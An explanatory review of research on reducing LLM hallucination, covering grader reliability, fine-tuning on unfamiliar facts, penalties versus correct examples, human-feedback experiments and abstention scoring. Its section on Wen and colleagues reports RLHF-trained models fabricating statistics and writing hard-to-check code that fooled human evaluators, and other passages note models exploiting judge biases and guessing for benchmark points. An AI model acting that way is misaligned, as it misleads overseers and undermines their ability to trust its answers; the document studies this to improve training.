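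In general, if a share *p* of claims is false, and the grader flags a share *a* of false claims and *b* of true ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}.$$

The audits make it possible to do the same calculation for real judges. GPT-5-mini caught 99.5% of the incorrect TruthfulQA answers and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the correct ones. For the legal judge, the figures were 97% and 15%. If these rates stayed the same while errors became rarer, the share of correct alarms would be:

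| Claims that are false | 90% grader | GPT-5-mini on TruthfulQA | Legal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| 20% | 69% | 75% | 62% |
| 5% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| 1% | 8% | 11% | 6% |

If 5% of a model's claims are false, an automated grader that agrees with people 95% of the time would be wrong about half of the claims it flags. Its approvals would be far more reliable. For example, if 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the grader judges 95% of both the true and the false claims correctly, it passes 860 claims, of which 855 are true. As a model makes fewer errors, such a grader becomes more useful for collecting correct examples and less useful for collecting labelled errors.

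However, the rates will probably change as models improve, because the easy errors tend to disappear first and the remaining ones take longer to check. Huang and colleagues note that checking a single claim in a research report can take hours, and that noise in human labels becomes more of a bottleneck as models improve. If the grader in the example caught only half of the remaining errors, 21% of the statements it flagged would be false.

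Better graders can offset this, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. If 5% of claims are false and a grader catches 90% of them, it can flag only about 0.5% of true claims for 90% of its flags to be correct. The human labels in most of these audits are too inconsistent to confirm a rate that low.

Checking only the flagged claims a second time takes less work. An equally accurate grader whose mistakes are independent of the first one's would confirm about 41 of the 45 correctly flagged claims and only about 10 of the 95 wrongly flagged ones, so about 81% of the claims flagged twice would actually be false. If the second grader made the same mistakes as the first, the second check would add nothing.

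### Random and systematic errors in a reward

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. True answers then earn 1 − *b* on average and false ones 1 − *a*, a difference of *a* − *b*. For the 90% grader this difference is 0.8, however rare false answers are. If the grader's mistakes are random, training still favours true answers, but noise in the reward slows learning. Whether an answer is true accounts for 64% of the variance in the reward when half of all answers are false, 25% when 5% are false, and only 7% when 1% are false. More data or more raters per answer can average out this kind of noise.

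Averaging doesn't help if the mistakes depend on something the model can change. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a reward that subtracted a point for each answer marked as factually wrong would have favoured the assertive style, which had the most errors. A model trained on such a reward could score better by sounding more certain, and Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models sound more certain.

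The studies measured different kinds of error. Kappa values show how inconsistent raters are, but Huang and colleagues point out that agreement cannot reveal systematic errors that raters share. Overall accuracy, such as the specialists' 60.8%, reflects both inconsistency and systematic error. Hosking and colleagues measured systematic error most directly, because they deliberately varied the style. The Polish legal exam study found a similar bias towards style and length in a model judge, but it did not vary them experimentally.

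Model judges may make fewer random errors than people, but this also means they repeat their mistakes. When *FACTUM* varied the randomness of the judge's output, the labels changed by less than 1.5%. A model in training can exploit a consistent mistake more easily than a random one. For instance, the legal judge tends to fail vague answers, so training with it would reward a model for adding detail, whether or not the model had grounds for it.

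*Max-pooling Network Revisited* warns that a probe trained on a judge's labels can inherit such habits. Fonseca and colleagues' AUROC of 0.91 doesn't show how much their detector has done so, because they computed it from the same judge's labels. If the judge marks "Greta Gerwig" as a hallucination, a detector scores better for doing the same. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest using detectors as rewards, and training would then directly reward a model for output that fits these habits.

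## Experiments comparing correct examples with labelled errors

The theorems mostly assume unlimited data, so they don't show whether labelled errors reduce hallucination more than correct examples do when a developer trains a real model on a limited budget. Training experiments have only partly settled this question. Training a model on true statements can make it hallucinate more if those statements are new to it, and penalising wrong answers works well in mathematics, but the effect of the labels on factual errors is harder to isolate.

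### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on true answers to questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They first sorted the questions by what the model already knew. They asked each question using ten different prompts, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on questions outside the training data.

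The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm came late. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving these facts out of the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the models had memorised everything, and those with more unknown facts in their training data did worse. A straight-line formula fits the results closely:

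$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U.$$

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, as shares of the whole training set. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Training only on unknown facts reduced accuracy the most. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The model gave false answers to many of these questions even though every training example was true.

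Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found a similar problem with longer texts. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents. With retrieval, 55.4% of atomic claims (single checkable statements) were correct, against 39.1% without. Yet a model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies scored only 35.7%, while one fine-tuned on biographies written without retrieval scored 37.9%. The gap is small for a test on biographies of 183 people, but the more accurate training text clearly did not produce a more accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) later found, consistent with this result, that models hallucinate least when fine-tuned on claims that their internal states indicate they treat as true.

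*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the models learned unknown facts, but stayed stable when training used only known facts. Gekhman worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent, but it shows that the effect is not limited to PaLM.

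The two papers explain the effect differently. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer without grounds. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random identifiers. Training on facts with realistic names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, whereas training on a million facts with random identifiers caused almost none. A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the damage to new facts interfering with similar facts the model already stored.

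Their measure covers only questions the model could answer before training, however. A habit of guessing may matter more for questions it never could answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide some evidence of this. They trained Qwen 3 4B on the same prompts while varying how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model already knew, then asked for 500 biographies:

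| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Correct claims | Share of claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same 302 refusals. The model learned to refuse often only when the other answers in the set stayed within its knowledge, probably because unfamiliar claims in those answers taught it to answer instead. Training on the fully known mixture led to about 2,500 false claims, compared with about 6,500 for the half-known mixture, but it also led to over a third fewer correct claims.

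### What one training step does

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of example affect abstention. A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose that it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the right answer 0.3 and "I don't know" 0.1. A supervised step on answer *y* changes the logit of each answer *v* by

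$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[v=y]-p_v\big),$$

where *p_v* is the current probability of *v*, η is the step size, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the training answer and 0 for the others. A step that penalises a sampled answer has the same size and the opposite sign. With η = 1:

| Answer | Probability before | Logit change from training on the right answer | Probability after | Logit change from penalising the wrong answer | Probability after |
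|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | −0.6 | 32% | −0.4 | 44% |
| Right | 30% | +0.7 | 59% | +0.3 | 44% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | −0.1 | 9% | +0.1 | 12% |

Only the penalty raises the logit of "I don't know". How much the two updates differ in their effect on its probability depends on the step size. With η = 0.1, the probability of abstaining rises slightly after either update, to 10.04% after the supervised step and 10.24% after the penalty, because the wrong answer loses enough probability for both alternatives to gain. But if supervised training on the right answer continues, the probability of abstaining eventually falls towards zero.

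The supervised step raises the right answer's logit more, but someone has to supply that answer. The penalty only requires knowing that the sampled answer is wrong, but it doesn't show what to write instead. If the second answer is also false, penalising the first raises the second's logit by 0.3, three times as much as that of "I don't know". Further samples correct this. Averaged over everything the model might sample, penalties lower the logits of the two false answers by 0.06 and 0.03 and raise that of "I don't know" by 0.09.

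A demonstration of "I don't know" has a much larger effect than a penalty, since it raises the logit for that answer by 0.9 in a single step. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions in the half-unknown mixture with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 22% of test questions wrongly, down from 57%, and 36% correctly, down from 43%. After 50 passes it still answered only 21% wrongly, so the late damage had disappeared.

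The training data in that experiment contained no labelled errors, but the researchers had to compare the model's own answers with the true ones to choose where to put "I don't know". The model's errors therefore shaped the training data, even though the loss never penalised them. The three-answer calculation also leaves out an important part of training, how changing the model's answer to one question affects its answers to others.

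### Correct answers only, wrong answers only, or both

The most direct comparison comes from mathematics. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, let a model write eight answers to each problem and had a program check them. In one run they trained only on the correct answers, and in another they only penalised the incorrect ones. Their loss multiplies the logit changes above by the probability of the sampled answer, which leaves their directions unchanged. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

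| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, at least one success in 256 | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 |
| Both (GRPO, a group-relative method) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all the improvement on MATH, although the model never trained on a correct answer. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on correct answers alone brought no improvement, while penalties alone did about as well as GRPO. All the methods used the same problems and generated the same number of answers per problem. The runs that used only correct answers or only penalties discarded some of those answers, so they trained on fewer examples than the combined runs.

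These figures measure reasoning accuracy, not hallucination. The models received no reward for abstaining, though later experiments on scoring do vary this. In mathematics, a model that stops making one mistake can often find another route to the solution. Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as refining what the model already knows. When a model doesn't know a person's birthday, though, moving probability to the next most plausible date replaces one false answer with another. The greater variety of answers helps over 256 attempts, but it is of little use to someone who can't check them.

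Penalties alone also became unstable. Performance declined noticeably when training continued over hundreds of steps, and giving correct answers a small weight prevented this.

The method also depends on a checker that catches enough errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty for each problem according to the answers the checker has not rejected. It came first in nine of ten comparisons on reasoning benchmarks. The exception was one of the two models on OlympiadBench, where the checker missed the largest share of wrong answers. Training without a checker, which only made the model more certain of its own output, gave almost no improvement. This fits the theoretical argument that useful labels must add outside information.

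Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, ran a comparison on factual questions. They continued the pretraining of base models with correct statements only, with preference pairs only, or with both, and kept the amount of data equal. Each pair set the true answer against a false one that the model tended to give to questions of that type. The accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of questions was:

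| Training | PopQA, Qwen3-4B | PopQA, Qwen3-8B | Wikidata, Qwen3-4B | Wikidata, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| Preference pairs only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
| Correct statements only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 47.6 |

Adding pairs of true and false answers to training on correct statements improved accuracy by 8 to 16 points in all four cases. This is the best evidence here that training on errors as well as correct text helps with factual questions. On PopQA, training on the pairs alone made both models worse. DPO, which was used to train on the pairs, depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training can widen that gap by lowering the true answer's log-probability by 1 and the false answer's by 3, which leaves more probability for other answers. The additional loss on correct statements counteracts this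 by directly raising the probability of the true answer.

Every pair includes the true answer, so the experiment has no run with false answers alone. Liu and colleagues apparently also tested the models on facts from the training data, so the improvement may reflect better memorisation rather than fewer errors about other facts. They measured accuracy without abstention, and a model can improve on this measure only by giving more right answers. It is unknown whether the training would make a model more cautious about facts it has never seen.

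In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that each wrong answer improved performance on multiple-choice questions much more than each correct one during a critical phase of training. Plausible wrong answers had the greatest influence, and training on correct answers alone did little to make them less probable. The calculation above would predict the opposite for the question used in training, where the plausible wrong answer loses the most probability. The result suggests that this loss carries over poorly to plausible wrong answers on other questions. However, choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer without inventing anything.

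### Separating the labels from the source of the text

Methods that use labelled errors usually also train on the model's own output, unlike ordinary fine-tuning. If such a method does better, the improvement may come from the labels or from training on text closer to what the model would write.

The source of the training text itself affects how much a model forgets. According to *Retaining by Doing* (2025), reinforcement learning causes little forgetting mainly because it trains on answers that the current model generates. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run also reduced forgetting, but fine-tuning on answers from the initial model alone did not prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting while leaving the correct training text unchanged. They added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, which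 cut the loss on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This method needs no labelled errors, so before crediting labels with preventing such forgetting, researchers would have to rule out the simpler explanation that the model's output probabilities stayed close to their earlier values.

Training on the model's own text is not sufficient either, because that text contains falsehoods. Becker and colleagues tested the fine-tuning step of *FLAME* on Qwen 3 4B, using the base model's own answers to factual prompts. This did no better than ordinary fine-tuning: 34.0% of claims in biographies were correct, compared with 36.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. When they checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims before training, the share rose to 37.8%. Filtering out errors therefore helped without any penalty for them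 in the loss. However, part of the gain may have come from GPT-4o mini, which rewrote the filtered answers, and the trained model also made only about half as many correct claims.

Training a model on labelled errors doesn't make up for correct answers that are unfamiliar to it. When Lin and colleagues used the retrieval-based biographies as preferred answers and the model's own as rejected ones, only 23.5% of the resulting model's claims were correct. The figure was 41.6% when both the preferred and rejected answers came from the model and were selected by a fact-checker. Later experiments on long answers develop this method further.

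In a broader study of preference training, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separately examined the effects of sampling from the current model and lowering the probability of poor answers. Both generally improved on fine-tuning with a fixed set of good answers, but the study concerned preferences rather than truth.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison avoids the confound because the model wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers. The confound remains in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where the correct statements came from a dataset and the false answers came from the model's own tendencies. A test for hallucination without this confound would apply the mathematics design to factual questions. One run would train on answers that a checker had marked correct, another would penalise answers marked incorrect,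 and a third would do both with the same number of answers. The test would use new questions and count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately. None of the factual experiments above meets all these conditions.

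## Experiments with human feedback

Most of the experiments so far used labels from programs, models or existing datasets. Programs can't check many of the statements an assistant writes, so developers have also trained models on people's judgements. An early large example is InstructGPT, a series of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. People strongly preferred its answers, but it made up information more often than a version trained on demonstrations alone.

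### One overall preference

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The supervised stage used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, contractors also ranked between four and nine model answers. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of answers, so the reward model learned from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, and when two did, they agreed about 73% of the time.

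The reward model learned only from these rankings. Contractors also answered a yes-or-no question about hallucination, but Ouyang and colleagues used the answers only to evaluate the models. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

They measured hallucination on closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain nothing that is missing from the input. The paper's main comparison is favourable to RLHF: GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. The post that announced the models, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also covers the supervised model. OpenAI gives these figures:

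| Model | Hallucination rate | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Supervised only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT, with RLHF | 17.2% | 41.3% |

So RLHF did worse than supervision alone on this measure. The post's figure for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, but it is still more than twice the supervised model's rate. Contractors nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest supervised model in about 73% of comparisons. Those comparisons covered all kinds of prompts, and summarisation, closed question answering and extraction made up only about 9% of the prompts used for the rankings.

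No experiment isolated the cause, but results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, suggest one possibility. An automatic grader rated 51.5% of the largest supervised model's answers as true, but only 27.1% as both true and informative. For the largest InstructGPT model, the figures were 71.2% and 68.9%. A model that often gives uninformative answers has fewer opportunities to invent things, and training with contractors who put helpfulness first would make such answers less common. However, the automatic grader overstated the gains on TruthfulQA, and human raters found only a small but significant improvement over GPT-3.

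Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told the contractors who ranked its answers to reward humility about what one knows. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer and no hard scientific evidence, but it also invented a source, attributing a theory about the benefits of eating socks to "some experts".

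InstructGPT is one old series of models, but Lin and colleagues similarly observed while developing *FLAME* that conventional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often led to more false claims.

### Giving the labeller evidence

Two other projects from the same period as InstructGPT had the model supply its evidence along with the answer.

For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. The model searched, collected quotations from the pages it opened, and wrote an answer that cited them. It learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Labellers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. Most questions came from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five".

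The references let labellers judge whether the quotations supported each claim, instead of having to research an unfamiliar subject. People preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. In this system, the model trained on demonstrations wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. The system did not use reinforcement learning, so the human comparisons affected which answer was picked but did not change the model that wrote it.

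*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, introduced DeepMind's GopherCite in 2022. GopherCite gave a quotation from a web page with each answer, and the software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible response to the question and whether the quotation supported it. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on factual questions that people had typed into Google, and 67% of the time on questions from the Reddit forum. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least certain, these rates rose to 90% and 80%.

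Such a rating can correctly indicate that the evidence supports an answer even when the answer is false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Nakano and colleagues expected a related problem with more capable models, which might select sources that labellers would find convincing even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence.

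Neither set of results shows how much seeing evidence improved the labellers' labels. Search also gave the models facts they might not have known, which could have reduced errors even if the labels had been no better.

### A separate reward for each kind of error

Evidence helps a labeller find a false sentence, but an overall preference does not record which sentence was false. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked people to mark errors in the text itself. The labellers checked answers to roughly 3,000 questions against relevant Wikipedia passages. They marked parts that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted missing information.

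Each category of error trained its own reward model. One scored short parts of sentences for relevance, another scored each sentence for factual errors, and a third scored the whole answer for completeness. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the total reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} r_k(x,y,j).$$

Here *k* is the category of error, *L_k* is the number of segments its reward model scores, and *w_k* is a weight the developer chooses. Training assigns each reward to the end of its segment. The factual reward is +1 for a sentence with no detected error and −1 otherwise.

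For example, suppose that a model writes four-sentence answers in which three quarters of the sentences are true, and that each true sentence earns a factual reward of 1 and each false one −1. The average reward is then 0.5 per sentence, or 2 per answer. An answer with one false sentence also earns 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, so training on the total alone gives the model no signal to change any part of it. With a separate reward for each sentence, the false sentence scores 1.5 below average and each of the others scores 0.5 above it.

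A labeller giving an overall preference may choose an answer with three useful true sentences and one false one over a shorter answer that is entirely true. Reinforcement learning then makes the false sentence more likely along with the useful ones. Separate rewards still credit the longer answer for completeness but penalise the false sentence. However, a model that earns +1 for every sentence without an error can increase its reward by adding obvious truths, so the relevance reward has to discourage padding.

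Wu and colleagues also collected overall preferences on the same task and trained a comparison model on them. In human evaluation, the model with separate rewards made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. This directly supports using labels that locate errors, but the experiment used a small T5 model, and labellers were given the relevant passages. It did not test whether a stronger model could learn to write false sentences that labellers would miss.

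### More convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness.

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. The first was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the second on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three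 minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The second task was programming, using problems from the APPS benchmark and a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests, so they gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests.

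In each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
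| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to the model failing different questions. In the first row, evaluators gave the wrong verdict more than half the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

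Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for their results. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model's output, so a few gullible people did not account for the increase. The evaluators also kept trying, and on programming tasks they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. Reinforcement learning could also improve the models. When it rewarded actual correctness, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people much less often.

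The models' wrong answers changed after training. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but contained an error that the evaluator easily found.

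This also makes later feedback less useful. Suppose that evaluators approve 80% (an invented figure) of true answers both before and after training. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the gap in approval between true and false answers would shrink from 33 percentage points to 10. New approval labels from the same evaluators would then carry much less information about truth than the first set.

The study shows that this failure can occur, but it does not measure how common it is in deployed models. The models were small and could not abstain from answering. In programming, a pair of tests replaced human feedback during training. This substitute was fairly realistic. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between an evaluator and actual correctness.

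### Time, expertise and more precise labels

One obvious criticism is that the three-minute time limit was too short. The QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With an hour, they would probably have caught more of the wrong answers, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit.

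The experiments partly test whether giving labellers more time during training helps. The first QuALITY reward model was trained on verdicts from people who had no time limit, yet approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. However, those people had judged arguments by other people and by GPT-4, not by the model in training. Despite their careful labels, the reward became unreliable once that model learned to exploit it. Collecting new labels as the model changes might help, if the labellers can still recognise its errors.

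A different form of evidence might have helped. The evaluators had the whole passage but not enough time to read it, and the model could quote selectively from it. GopherCite's exact quotations would have exposed invented statistics, because its software does not allow a quotation that is missing from the source. They would not have prevented selective quotation, which evaluators can detect only by reading the surrounding text.

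Expertise alone is also unlikely to be enough. The programming evaluators knew Python and could run the code, but still approved nearly half of the wrong programs after training. Zhang and colleagues note that even specialists in medicine and law have trouble spotting some hallucinations. In Huang and colleagues' study of research reports, specialists did much better when they compared two verdicts and the evidence for each. This result is about checking rather than training, but it suggests that how developers present the task matters as well as whom they hire.

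Labels for individual claims address a different weakness, because a labeller who must judge each sentence cannot approve a whole argument on general impression. A marked error also lowers the reward for the sentence that contains it. Wen and colleagues named this kind of feedback as a possible defence but did not test it, and Wu and colleagues' experiment did not measure how convincing the remaining errors were. Labels on individual claims also can't capture evidence that an answer leaves out.

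Replacing the evaluators with a probe did not work either. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model trained to write such code in response to a hidden trigger. The method did little better than guessing on their own programming model. A probe that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour can therefore still miss errors that arise from ordinary training.

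More detailed human feedback has become available since then. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists datasets with edits to model answers, including WikiPrefs and HelpSteer3, both from 2025. Its analysis of HelpSteer3 found that simple comparisons contained most of the information needed to recover annotators' overall preference, and that scores and written comments added only a little.

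That finding concerns how well feedback predicts preference, so it doesn't count against using detailed labels to reduce hallucination. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often approved false answers, so perfectly predicting their approval would reproduce those mistakes. The survey itself argues that locating the faulty step in a chain of reasoning needs richer feedback than a comparison.

These datasets alone don't show that training on expert corrections reduces hallucination. Neither do the 2025 and 2026 training experiments described earlier, since none of them had experts mark or correct a model's errors for training. A direct test would have the same experts spend equal time ranking answers, marking false claims and correcting them, then train a separate model on each kind of feedback. Other experts, with enough time to check every claim, would then count the errors that remained in each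 model's answers.

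## Experiments on scoring wrong answers and "I don't know"

When a question has a short known answer, such as a name or a date, the model's response is easy to grade. For such questions, the points a developer gives for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" largely determine whether the trained model guesses or abstains.

### When guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. If a model's best answer has probability *c* of being right, answering earns *c* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever *c* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where *c* is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

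Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. If only correct answers earn points, the model that guesses scores 64 and the one that abstains scores 60, even though the guesses include 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way, with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

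A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *p* points, answering earns *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) on average, which is above zero only when

$$c>\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and the guesser in the example scores 64 − 36 = 28. A confidence threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The September 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the correct value under its formula is 3.

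Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks, including existing ones such as the programming test SWE-bench, state in each prompt the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in a similar way. A model with 60% confidence in an answer should give it at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.75, which it can do only if the prompt states the threshold. Asking the same questions at several thresholds would show whether a model adjusts correctly, which they call behavioural calibration. They leave open whether existing models are calibrated in this way.

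### How GRPO turns scores into training

Several of the training experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a grader gives each answer *i* a reward *r_i*. Training then uses the answer's advantage, which shows how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how much the model can change in one step.

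Suppose that a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. A binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, so all eight responses score −1. None differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. If abstentions earn 0 instead, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Wrong answers then have an advantage of −0.58 and abstentions one of +1.73. Other groups of eight show what happens when the model sometimes knows the answer:

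| Group | Reward | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1, 0, −1 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1, 0, −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1, 0, −1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

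With rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, abstaining has a positive advantage exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The group's answers give a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right, so training favors abstaining when that estimate is below 50%.

Training on a group of responses that contains no abstentions cannot encourage a model to abstain. If the model abstains 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one abstention.

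### Three rewards in place of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested these rewards on factual questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark. A language model graded the answers. When Llama 3.1 8B also received retrieved documents, the results in per cent were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 52.9 |
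| Fine-tuning on true answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 59.4 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, +1, 0, −1 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 74.5 |

The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward halved the error rate but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. If the model trained with the binary reward had abstained on a random 24% of questions, about 46% of its responses would have been right and 30% wrong. The model trained with the three-way reward did much better, so it had learned to some extent when to abstain.

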